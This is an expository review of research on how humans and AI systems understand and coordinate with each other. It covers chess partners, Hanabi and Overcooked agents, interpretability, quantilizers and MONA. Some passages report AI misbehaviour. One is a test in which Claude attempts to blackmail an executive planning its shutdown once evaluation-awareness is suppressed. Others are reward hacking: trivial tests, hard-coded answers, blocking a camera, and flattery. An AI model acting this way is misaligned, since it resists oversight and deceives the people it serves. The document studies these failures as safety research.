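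A higher score sounds better, but Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, found a more complicated relation. They studied few-shot learning, in which a model learns a new category from a handful of examples. Their theory has a teacher who describes a new object to a student through similarity comparisons. If they disagree on a share ε of comparisons, each one conveys this many bits of useful information:

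C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

The student needs at least 1/C times as many comparisons as it would if the two always agreed.

| Share on which they disagree | Information per comparison (bits) | Comparisons needed, relative to full agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |

A student that disagrees with its teacher 90 per cent of the time can learn as fast as one that disagrees 10 per cent of the time, if it knows this and reverses every answer. At 50 per cent, it can learn nothing from the answers. Learning should therefore follow a U-shaped curve, best at high and low alignment and worst in between.

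Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 image models with more than 425,000 similarity judgements from about 1,200 people. The models most aligned with human judgements learnt best from few examples, and the least aligned did better than those in the middle. Alignment accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how well models learnt from a single example per category. The relation was weaker for pictures of clothing, and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the pictures in the similarity tests.

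The theory may not explain the whole curve. It predicts that the least aligned models will learn well only if they disagree with people more than half the time. A model that groups pictures in a useful way unrelated to the human way would agree with people about half the time and should learn worst. Some of the least aligned models may have done well for other reasons, such as how their developers trained them.

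This U-shaped curve describes how well a model learns from few examples, not how well people understand it, and nobody in the study tried to predict a model's answers or errors. In principle, the student in the theory could be a person learning from a machine. But at the low end of the curve, that person would have to know that nearly all their own similarity judgements were backwards and then reverse them, which hardly seems possible. Sucholutsky and Griffiths add that in fields such as protein folding and drug design, human ways of representing the problem may not help at all.

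### New words for machine concepts

A developer could leave the machine's concepts as they are and extend the human vocabulary. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) recommend this in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* because they expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as systems learn to do things no person can. Chess players have words such as "fork" and "pin" for patterns they often discuss, and people would need similar words for patterns that only a machine has found.

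Hewitt and colleagues think a long description in ordinary English might work in place of a new word, but would be too cumbersome for regular use and hard to combine with other ideas. They add that a new word helps keep people from assuming they already understand the concept. OpenAI researchers found a unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". An invented name would have reminded readers that the unit probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has identified.

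Hewitt and colleagues demonstrated the idea on Gemma, a language model that Google lets anyone download. A language model stores each word as a list of numbers. The researchers added new words and trained only the numbers for those words, so Gemma behaved as before whenever a prompt didn't include the new words.

Two of the new words conveyed human concepts to Gemma, and one of these meant "varied". When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma usually output 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20 per cent chance of including a number chosen at random, compared with 69 per cent for ten truly random guesses. Adding the new word to the prompt made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

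A third word was meant to convey a machine concept to people, Gemma's standard for a good answer. Gemma answered each question several times and graded its answers, and the researchers trained the word on the contrast between the best and the worst. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for the opposite, it refused on safety grounds. Gemma gave the two kinds of answer average grades of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, a modest difference. To learn what the word meant, the researchers also had to read the answers and describe them in ordinary English. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that people can have a word for a concept without understanding it. They think new words work best for concepts just beyond what a person already knows, like those that chess grandmasters have learnt from AlphaZero.

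A model may be able to help by explaining the new words. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught Gemma words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and very short answers, and then asked it what the words meant. To test each explanation, they put it into the prompt in place of the word. On average, the new words moved Gemma's behaviour 92 per cent of the way to the target, its longer explanations 83 per cent, and its best one-word synonyms 39 per cent.

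Some of the synonyms worked only on models. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant "one sentence long". Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length of its replies from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also cut the median length for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. A person told that the word meant "lack" would be unlikely to expect short answers. An explanation can therefore control a model well and still mislead the user. People already had all seven concepts, so the test couldn't show whether a model can explain a concept that is new to them.

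### Concepts that a model can already put into words

Language models also use some concepts internally that people can recognise without learning new words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for such concepts in Anthropic's Claude models. A language model processes text in layers, each passing a long list of numbers to the next. For every word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers found the pattern in those numbers that makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. They averaged across 1,000 texts to find patterns that didn't depend on one context, and called the space of these patterns the J-space.

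In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The pattern for "spider" appeared in its middle layers, though the word was in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing this pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps changed the answer as expected in 70 per cent of trials on 50 two-step questions.

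The model's machinery is quite unlike a brain. It runs through its layers once for each piece of text, without a brain's feedback loops, and it can look up its earlier internal states intact, while human working memory fades within seconds. Yet it reached the number of legs through the same intermediate idea a person would use. A system can therefore take some steps that people recognise even when its machinery is unlike a brain.

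Much of the model's processing happens outside the J-space. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The J-space accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's internal activity. Much of the rest appears to be grammar and bookkeeping, so this doesn't mean that nine tenths of the model's reasoning is hidden. According to Anthropic's summary, a model that couldn't use its J-space still conversed normally but lost its higher-order abilities.

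People can't report most of what their brains do either, but the unreported part is similar from person to person, so a listener can fill in what a speaker leaves out. Someone who reads "spider" in a model's J-space can't assume that the rest of the model treats spiders as their own mind does.

The method also can't find concepts that people have no word for, because it starts from the model's vocabulary, and mostly from single words. It lists concepts without showing how they relate, and some of the lists made no sense to the researchers. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space if training had made the behaviour automatic.

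Even so, the readings can reveal something that behaviour doesn't. In a test of whether Sonnet 4.5 would blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space as the model read the scenario. It attempted no blackmail in 180 runs, but when the researchers suppressed the patterns for such words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Someone who had watched only the ordinary runs would have had no sign of this, as the dilemma predicts for an observer who relies on past behaviour. Suppressing the patterns isn't the same as putting the model in a real situation, and the model still declined in most runs. The researchers also couldn't tell from the word "fake" what the model would do if it took the scenario to be real, so they had to suppress the patterns and run the test again.

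## Acting so that a weaker partner can carry on

Reading a model's internal concepts takes laboratory tools and time, which a chess player doesn't have in the middle of a game. She may not need them, because a move that leaves her a position she can play well helps her even if she doesn't know how the engine chose it. Hamade and colleagues call an agent skill-compatible if it works well with much weaker partners. To measure this, they turned the handover from engine to weaker partner into a game.

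### Two team games

In each game, two teams play each other, each with a strong and a weak partner. In the first game, a coin toss before every turn decides which partner moves. In the second, a variant called hand and brain that people also play for fun, the strong partner names a kind of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner chooses a move with it. The partners can't confer.

Hamade and colleagues used Maia, a program that imitates club players, as the weak partner and compared new strong partners with Leela, a superhuman engine. Leela is at a disadvantage in these games because its search assumes that a player of its own strength will make every later move. Suppose it is considering a move in the coin-toss game that gives the team an 80 per cent chance of winning with the one good continuation and a 30 per cent chance with any other. The weak partner finds the good continuation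 a fifth of the time, so the team's average chance of winning after the move is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 30 = 40 per cent.

| Move | Strong partner continues | Weak partner continues | Average over the coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| B | 65% | 60% | 62.5% |

Leela would play A, but B is better for the team. Leaving out the opponents' reply, the value of a move m to the team is

V(m) = ½ S(m) + ½ Σ π(a) W(a)

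S(m) is the chance of winning if the strong partner continues. The sum runs over the weak partner's possible continuations a, where π(a) is the probability that it plays a and W(a) is the chance of winning afterwards. If the weak partner is a person, π is her human policy. The best move therefore depends on the weak partner. If the weak partner found the good continuation after A more than 30 per cent of the time, A would be the better choice.

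Hand and brain has a similar problem. The best move on the board may be a knight move that wins 70 per cent of the time, but if the weak partner finds it only one time in three and otherwise plays a knight move that wins 40 per cent of the time, naming the knight wins 50 per cent of the time. Naming a rook is better if every likely rook move wins 55 per cent of the time.

### Three agents built for the pairing

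Hamade and colleagues built three kinds of agent that take the weak players into account:

- The first searches through future positions as Leela does, but uses Maia to guide the search, so that it considers the moves weak players are likely to make as well as the best ones.
- The second looks a short way ahead. For each candidate move, it goes through the players who might take the next turns, weights their possible moves by probability, and uses Leela to evaluate the positions that result. It then plays the move with the highest average, which extends the calculation in the table to the opponents' replies.
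- The third starts from Leela's neural network and retrains it on team games. Positions in which weak partners often go wrong lead to more losses in these games, so the network learns to value them less.

The compatible agents then led teams against teams led by Leela. A win earned one point and a draw half a point, so evenly matched teams would each score 50 per cent. The best compatible agents scored up to about 66 per cent in the coin-toss game and 60 per cent in hand and brain. In ordinary chess without partners, the compatible agents scored only between 0.5 and 14 per cent.

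The Elo scale of chess strength converts expected scores into rating differences. A score of 66 per cent corresponds to a lead of about 115 points, and a score of 60 per cent to a lead of about 70. The scores in ordinary chess correspond to deficits of roughly 315 to 920 points, so the agents gave up much individual strength and still made better partners. Bansal and colleagues, by contrast, found hardly any gain on real data from choosing a less accurate classifier for the team's sake, probably because their user could settle each case and move on, whereas a chess move determines what the partner has to deal with next.

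To test whether playing like a human was enough to make a good partner, Hamade and colleagues put Maia in the strong role, and it did badly. Maia's moves are typical of its weak partner's play, but it makes the same mistakes and doesn't avoid positions in which its partner will blunder. So the strongest engine and the most human-like one both made worse partners than agents built for the pairing. A designer could also seek a compromise by penalising a strong agent for departing from the human policy, but the compatible agents didn't have to resemble Maia, only to take account of what it would do next.

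Hamade and colleagues also examined how the weak players performed after a compatible agent's moves, and found that the agent can gain in two ways. It can help its own partner by leaving positions in which that partner makes smaller mistakes, or trick the other team's weak player into larger ones. A doctor and a program treating a patient have no opponent, so only helping is useful to them. The scores therefore probably overstate how much the same methods would add to purely cooperative work.

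Chess also provides data and evaluations that such work often lacks. Developers can learn a human policy from the millions of human games recorded on Lichess, and they can use Leela to estimate the chance of winning from any position. A developer of a medical system would need a comparable record of how doctors continue from a half-finished treatment plan, and a reliable estimate of how each continuation turns out.

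### Testing with people instead of programs

*Chessformer* (2026), a paper on modelling chess play, describes these experiments as an investigation of human-AI cooperation, but the weak partners were programs. How far the results apply to people depends on how well Maia represents human players.

*Modeling the Centaur* (2024) puts Maia's accuracy at over 50 per cent, in a game that averages more than 30 available moves per turn. The researchers worried that a stronger partner might lead Maia into positions unlike those in its training games, where it might stop playing like a person. They had a Maia-Leela team play the engine Stockfish, choosing at random between the two programs' recommendations at each move, much as in the coin-toss game. Maia kept most of the human habits they looked for, such as favouring captures, checks and castling, but it didn't show the human reluctance to move pieces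 backwards. Maia therefore seems a reasonable substitute for a club player, though it lacks some human weaknesses that a good partner would have to allow for.

It also represents players in general, while a user wants a partner that suits her. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) presents Maia4All, which adapts the model to an individual player. With 20 of her games, it predicts her moves about 1.9 percentage points better than a starting model matched only to her strength. Building an agent for one person would therefore not require thousands of games, though the agent might not differ much from one built for her level.

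Other work suggests that human players have trouble with positions engines recommend. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that the sequences of moves engines recommend are often too difficult for most players, especially non-experts. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) reports that positions an engine rates as equal can consistently favour one side when people play them.

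People have also played hand and brain with Maia. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), participants chose which role to give a version of Maia that played like an intermediate club player. Maia was chosen over a stronger engine partly because it makes human-like mistakes, so participants couldn't trust it blindly. The researchers were studying when people switch roles, so the experiment doesn't show whether a skill-compatible partner would have helped people more than Leela would have.

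*Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a player can follow up. The researchers use a language model to describe the most important branches of a chess engine's strategy. They then measure how well a player can follow the strategy from the description, both when the opponent replies as expected and when the opponent deviates. The descriptions were useful to both language models and human players. This approach leaves the engine's strategy unchanged and helps the weaker player follow it, whereas Hamade and colleagues changed the moves.

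### Cooking with a partner who behaves differently

Tests with people are more common in cooperative games, where there is no opponent to trick. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses a small example to explain why methods that succeed in competitive games can fail in cooperative ones. In the competitive game, the agent assumes its opponent will play perfectly and expects 3 points, but gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent assumes the same of its partner and chooses the branch worth 8 points, but the partner makes a mistake and they get 1, the worst possible result.

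The test used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and serve the soup, and both earn 20 points for each one served. Some of the five kitchens were so cramped that the cooks easily got in each other's way.

Carroll and colleagues trained one type of agent with copies of itself, a method called self-play, and another with a population of similar agents. For a third type, they collected about 16 games played by pairs of people in each kitchen and trained a simple model to imitate the players. They then trained the agent to earn as many points as possible with that model as its partner.

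They paired all three types with a second human model, trained on separate games. The agents that had never trained with human data did far worse with this partner than with copies of themselves, while the agent trained with a human model did much better. The imitation model usually scored in between. It failed less badly than Maia did in the strong role, perhaps because a good cook needs little more skill than an ordinary player, while Leela is far stronger than a club player.

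Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with a human model scored significantly higher overall than both others. It did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. In some cases it did better with a human than two humans did together. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people learnt to work around the self-play agents, for example by staying out of the way when an agent would only take one particular route to deliver a soup.

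If so, people made up for some of the agents' lack of compatibility. A human might also cope with Leela better than Maia did, because Maia doesn't learn its partner's habits during a game, as a human can. The advantage of the compatible chess agents might then shrink too. But people may find it harder to adapt in chess, since working out the point of Leela's last move is harder than stepping aside for a cook that doesn't give way.

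In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot and waited there for soup while the human filled the bottom one. In another, they moved as if everyone would walk round the counter in the same direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The agent trained with a human model used both pots and could either lead or follow.

A wrong partner model can also do harm. Carroll and colleagues built a planning agent that worked well when they gave it the exact model of its partner. When they gave it a different human model, it sometimes got stuck in loops and did much worse. Any agent that relies on a forecast of how its partner will carry on could fail in a similar way.

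Later work found similar failures when a person's preferences differed from those in training. In an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a player wants to make tomato soup, but an agent trained with a varied set of self-play partners adds onions to the pot, which makes the soup worthless. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024) describes an agent, of the kind Carroll and colleagues trained, that stands still for most of the game when the person follows her own strategy. Neither person played badly, but training had prepared the agents for a weaker or different player and not for one with her own plan.

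One remedy is to train agents with partners who follow a wider range of conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people. In the kitchen where cooks have to agree on a direction, only the agent called CoMeDi beat the 3.25 that people averaged with an expert human partner, and the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). *CooT* (2025) follows another of Carroll and colleagues' suggestions, an agent that adapts to each new partner during play.

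### Hints that only a copy understands

In the card game Hanabi, players can see their partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or spend a token to tell the partner which of her cards have a certain colour or number. Together they try to build five piles in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Since hints are scarce, good partners infer more from them than their literal content.

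Agents that train together can settle on a code that nobody else knows. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learnt to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable. In 2021, Siu, Peña and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, collected the average scores that earlier work had reported for two-player games:

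| Agent | How it works | With a copy of itself | With other agents | With people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACHA | Learned | 22.7 | 1.0 | – |
| SAD | Learned | 24.0 | 3.0 | – |
| SAD+AUX | Learned | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play | Learned | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |
| Intentional AI | Rules | 12.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 |

The conditions varied between studies, so small differences mean little. But an agent's score with a copy of itself is clearly a poor guide to its score with people. SAD+AUX scored nearly twice as much as Intentional AI when each played with a copy of itself, but much less than Intentional AI when they played with humans. Even SAD+AUX's good score with other agents didn't predict how it would do with people. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) had already found that learned agents from separate training runs scored barely above zero together.

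Other-Play's training discourages private codes. Siu and colleagues compared it with SmartBot, the best rule-based agent at the time, in an experiment with 29 people. Each person played three games with each agent without knowing which was which. The scores didn't differ significantly (p = 0.709), but people preferred SmartBot on every question except mental workload. They trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better player. There could still be a real difference in performance that the experiment was too small to detect, given how much the scores varied, but the results clearly show that preference can differ from performance. One participant scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, and still gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference.

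Experienced players disliked Other-Play most, while novices rated the two agents about equally. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which doesn't work with a partner whose play they can't interpret. Some participants reported a low workload with Other-Play because they had given up working with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away", after the agent ignored several hints.

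The same group repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025). Each of 241 people played four games with each of two of the eight agents and rated their teamwork from 0 to 35. SmartBot and Other-Play received similar ratings, so the earlier preference for the rule-based agent did not clearly reappear. The mix of participants may explain the difference, since 19 of the 29 people in the first experiment rated themselves as experienced players.

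Some of the highest ratings went to Off-Belief agents, which learn by reinforcement, so people in the first experiment weren't objecting to learned agents as such. Off-Belief agents avoid private codes in a different way. The simplest version acts only on the facts of the game, such as what a hint literally reveals about the cards, and the more advanced versions build on it. The simplest version scored 21.3 with a copy of itself, compared with 23.9 for Other-Play.

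Excluding an agent that moved at random, the score that a person and agent achieved together explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in teamwork ratings. Obvious blunders seemed to matter more. Participants could click a button to mark a partner's move as questionable. Of the clicks made after an agent played a card, 43 per cent were for plays that the agent had enough information to know were invalid. Siu and colleagues also calculate that ratings fall by 9 points for each extra percentage point of turns on which an agent discards a card it should know is playable. In games with other agents, all but the random agent did this on at most 0.5 per cent of turns, so the figure extrapolates well beyond the data.

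They also recommend that developers train agents to avoid moves that look bad in the short term, even when they are good, or explain such moves beforehand. Avoiding them could remove the moves that a human partner would never have found. An agent trained to raise its team's score has a reason to keep a strange move if its partner can still carry on from it, whereas one trained to please its partner might drop it. Scoring well and pleasing the partner therefore need separate measurements. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) uses Hanabi games by 94 people to help develop questionnaires on how cooperative a partner seems.

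Training with an imitation of a human has also worked in Hanabi. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) describes an agent that trained with a model of a single person and developed a style that complemented that person's. It averaged 16.5 points with new human partners, close to the 17-point average for pairs of humans on an online Hanabi site. Apparently, an agent can learn something general about human partners by training with a model of one person.

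### Following up without knowing why

These games suggest a practical definition of interpretability, in which an action is interpretable to a weaker agent if that agent can follow it up well. *Human-AI Symbiosis* uses a more common definition, in which behaviour is interpretable if it makes sense given what the person expects. An engine might give up its queen for two lesser pieces, which no club player would expect, but leave a position in which all the moves that come naturally to such a player are good. Giving up the queen is then interpretable by the first definition but probably not by the second.

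The practical definition eases the conflict between predictability and complementarity. The user doesn't need to foresee the system's action, as long as she can manage the situation it creates. She also doesn't need to describe or rate anything, because her results show whether she could carry on. Instead, the system has to predict what she will do, which is easier when there are many records of what people do.

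But the definition doesn't require the weaker agent to know why the action was good. Maia can follow up a compatible agent's moves without being able to give a reason for any of them. A club player could win from the position after the queen sacrifice and never notice the danger the engine had avoided. She would be no better at judging the engine's next move, and she might not notice if the engine had made a mistake. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) presents QUEEN, a system that gives reasons in ordinary language along with its moves. Explaining a move doesn't necessarily make it easy to follow up, since a player might understand the reasons and still fail to find the next move.

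An agent that always leaves the user in a manageable position may also keep her from improving. In the coin-toss example, A becomes the better move once the weak partner finds the right continuation more than 30 per cent of the time. A person could reach that level with practice, but if the agent always plays B, she never sees the position she would need to practise.

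## Staying close to human behaviour while improving on it

The skill-compatible chess agents chose their moves by predicting what a weaker partner would do next. A developer can also keep the system's own actions close to what people usually do, or close to actions whose purpose people can see, but the system must still have room to do better than people.

### A penalty for unusual actions

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, wanted game-playing programs that were both strong and human-like. Their method, piKL, starts from a human policy learnt from records of games and looks for the agent policy π with the highest score on

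expected value − λ × D(π, human)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent's policy is from the human one. It is the average of log(π(a)/human(a)) over the actions a that the agent takes. It equals zero when the two policies are the same and grows as the agent more often takes actions that people rarely take. λ sets the size of the penalty.

At the best policy, the agent can't gain by shifting a little probability from one action to another. This means that value(a) − λ log(π(a)/human(a)) must be the same for every action the agent might take. Rearranging gives

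π(a) ∝ human(a) × exp(value(a)/λ)

The agent multiplies each human probability by a factor that grows with the action's value, then scales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose people choose three actions with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the actions are worth 0, 1 and 3. At λ = 1 the products are 0.90, 0.245 and 0.201, so the agent's probabilities are about 0.67, 0.18 and 0.15. Someone who expects the usual human choice will still be right about two times in three. At λ = 0.5 the agent's probabilities are about 0.16, 0.12 and 0.72, so it usually chooses the action that people choose once in a hundred times.

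In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used ordinary tree search guided by a human policy. This search includes an approximate penalty of this kind. They added the search to three versions of Maia and to a model trained on professional Go games. The table gives the percentage of human moves that each model predicted correctly.

| Players predicted | Imitation alone | Search, best penalty | Search, weakest penalty tested |
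|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2 | 54.3 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.5 | 57.1 |

With a well-chosen penalty, search made the models better at predicting people and much stronger. With some settings that improved prediction, the models also won more than 90 per cent of games against the imitation model. This is probably because good players plan ahead and a model that only imitates them doesn't. The version of Maia trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 is weaker than those players, and search helped it most. Much of the gain therefore comes from catching up with the players in the records. It doesn't show that a program can play far better than them and still be easy to predict. With the weakest penalty, all four models predicted people worse than imitation alone did.

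Diplomacy is a harder test because it mixes competition with cooperation. Seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe at the same time, and a player can hardly win without help from others. In the version researchers used, players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves. At λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human moves about as well as imitation did and scored 1.4 times as high. At λ = 0.001, it predicted human moves better than search without a penalty did and scored about 5 per cent higher. A small penalty therefore improved the agent's play, at least against opponents that imitated people.

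*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) also applied the penalty for departing from human play during training. Agents trained without it moved further from human play as training went on, including one that started from a model of human play. Diplodocus-High, an agent trained with the penalty, raised its score while still predicting human moves well.

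They then ran a tournament of 200 games, each with one agent and six people from a pool of 62. The two Diplodocus agents averaged 27 and 26 per cent of the points, where an equal share would be 14 per cent. DORA, which had learnt only by playing against itself, averaged 13 per cent. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus outplays the best humans. But three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and all three chose a Diplodocus agent as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

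Diplodocus did well partly by predicting how people would play and only partly by playing like them. It assumed that the other players would have various values of λ, some of them large, but after the first turn it chose its own moves with λ = 0.0001. The Overcooked agent that trained with a model of human cooks also did well because it expected human partners.

The penalty also needs accurate values to work well. Game programs can learn them from millions of wins and losses, but a developer who scores medical plans or computer code may overlook something important. If the score badly overrates a rare action, the agent may choose it despite the penalty. In the three-action example, the values span 3 points, so no action can become more than exp(3/λ) times as likely as it is among people. This limit is about 20 times at λ = 1 and about 400 times at λ = 0.5. An error that widens the span would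 raise the limit.

### A cap on unusual actions

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a limit that holds however wrong the score is. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which introduces her work, gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Her alternative, the quantilizer, starts with a distribution of actions, such as those people would choose, ranks the actions by score, and picks at random from the best fraction q. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best tenth, in proportion to how often people choose each action.

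The guarantee takes two steps to derive. Restricting the choice to a fraction q of the human probability divides the probability of each remaining action by q, and the others drop to zero. So for every action,

quantilizer(a) ≤ human(a)/q

Now let harm(a) be the harm an action does, which can be any number from zero up. Multiplying both sides by harm(a) and adding over all actions gives

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (expected harm from people)/q

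If people cause a certain accident once in 100,000 actions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes it at most once in 1,000. This bound does not depend on the score, so it holds even if the score ranks every harmful action highest. The bound is of little use when people often do harm. If they cause the accident in 2 per cent of cases, the bound at q = 0.01 is 200 per cent, which rules out nothing.

The next table applies both methods to the three actions. The last column assumes that the rarest action's score of 3 is wrong and its true value is 0.

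| Method | Probabilities of the three actions | Average value if the score is right | Average value if the rarest action is worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 0.67, 0.18, 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.16, 0.12, 0.72 | 2.28 | 0.12 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0, 0.90, 0.10 | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0, 0, 1 | 3.00 | 0 |

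The quantilizer with q = 0.1 does well here because it can also choose a fairly common action of moderate value. With q = 0.01, it behaves just like a system that maximises the score, and it gets nothing if the score is wrong.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the guarantee in terms of performance. If the score overrates human actions by k on average and never underrates any action, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected score minus k/q. In the example, k is 0.01 × 3 = 0.03, so q = 0.1 guarantees at least 1.20 − 0.30 = 0.90, the value in the table. Carey also proves that when the score may underrate some actions as well, either pure imitation or pure maximisation has the better guarantee.

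Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score was a poor stand-in for the real aim. In one, a two-dimensional "hopper" was supposed to travel forward, but the score rewarded it for leaning forward, so an agent that maximised the score leant over and fell. In another, an agent playing video pinball trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely. The quantilizers beat the score-maximising agents on the real aim in all three tasks. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than imitating people on the hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball, so it was a poor guide to which task would go well. The agents had only a few hundred or a few thousand human demonstrations and only approximated the behaviour that the theorems describe.

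LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, but a rough version is easy to make with a model of human behaviour. As *Quantilizers and Generative Models* explains, a developer can draw many answers from the model and keep the one with the highest score. With 100 draws, an answer is at most 100 times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a single draw, so the same kind of bound applies as for a quantilizer.

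### Move 37

In 2016, AlphaGo astonished its opponent Lee Sedol with move 37 of their second game. The move looked like a blunder to top players at first, and they understood how good it was only after the game. DeepMind had trained one network to predict the moves of human experts. It then trained another to win games rather than predict moves accurately (Silver, 2016). By the first network's estimate, the chance that a person would play move 37 was about 1 in 10,000.

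A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that used this model could therefore have chosen the move at most 1 per cent of the time, even if its score had ranked the move first. To play it every time, q would have to be no more than 1 in 10,000. That setting would also allow 10,000 times as much harm as people cause, because the cap applies equally to brilliant and disastrous rare moves. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues similarly that a system that samples from human behaviour is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry, since people rarely do either.

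Under the penalty, whether the agent plays move 37 depends on how much better it is than the usual moves. If all the usual moves are equally good, the agent plays the rare move half the time when its advantage is λ log(10,000), or about 9.2λ. With λ = 0.01 and value measured as the chance of winning, the move would have to raise that chance by about 9 percentage points. A smaller λ would lower this threshold. That is reasonable in Go, where the program can measure winning exactly. In most other work, a high score for a strange action could mean that people had missed something or that the score was wrong.

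### Rewarding only foreseeable steps

People can often recognise good ideas that they would never have had. Limits based on how often people do something make no use of this ability. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses it by having an overseer judge each step before anyone knows how that step turns out.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the reward it earns at once and with the rewards that come later. An agent can therefore learn to set something up now that pays off many steps on, even if nobody understands how. MONA credits each action only with

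immediate reward + the overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but the overseer has to supply the foresight.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming task, then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward for tests that were valid and correct, even if they didn't cover the whole problem, and another for the share of tests its code passed. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9, and the code then earns 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1.0 on the trivial ones. Ordinary training credits the thorough tests with a total of 1.5 and the trivial ones with 1.9, so the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA credits both with 0.9, so the model has no reason to prefer the trivial ones.

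The results followed this pattern. Under ordinary training, the model learnt to write correct but overly simple tests, such as ones that all had the same answer. It earned more reward than the MONA model, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a "bad programmer" so that it had something to learn, and this instruction may have affected what it tried.

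The experiment with the longest sequences used a small grid where an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then collected the reward twice, while the MONA agent pushed in a single box as intended. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, agents had to plan a few steps further ahead to do the task well, but within a certain range of planning lengths they still did it without blocking the camera.

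The approval mustn't depend on what happens afterwards. In a further experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the results that a fixed copy of the model got when it finished the task, and the cheating came back. A developer who uses outcomes to try to improve the overseer's foresight can therefore lose the protection.

MONA doesn't help when the agent can cheat in a single step. In the programming task, the model could write code that checks for each test and returns the expected answer. A chatbot can also flatter the user in a single step.

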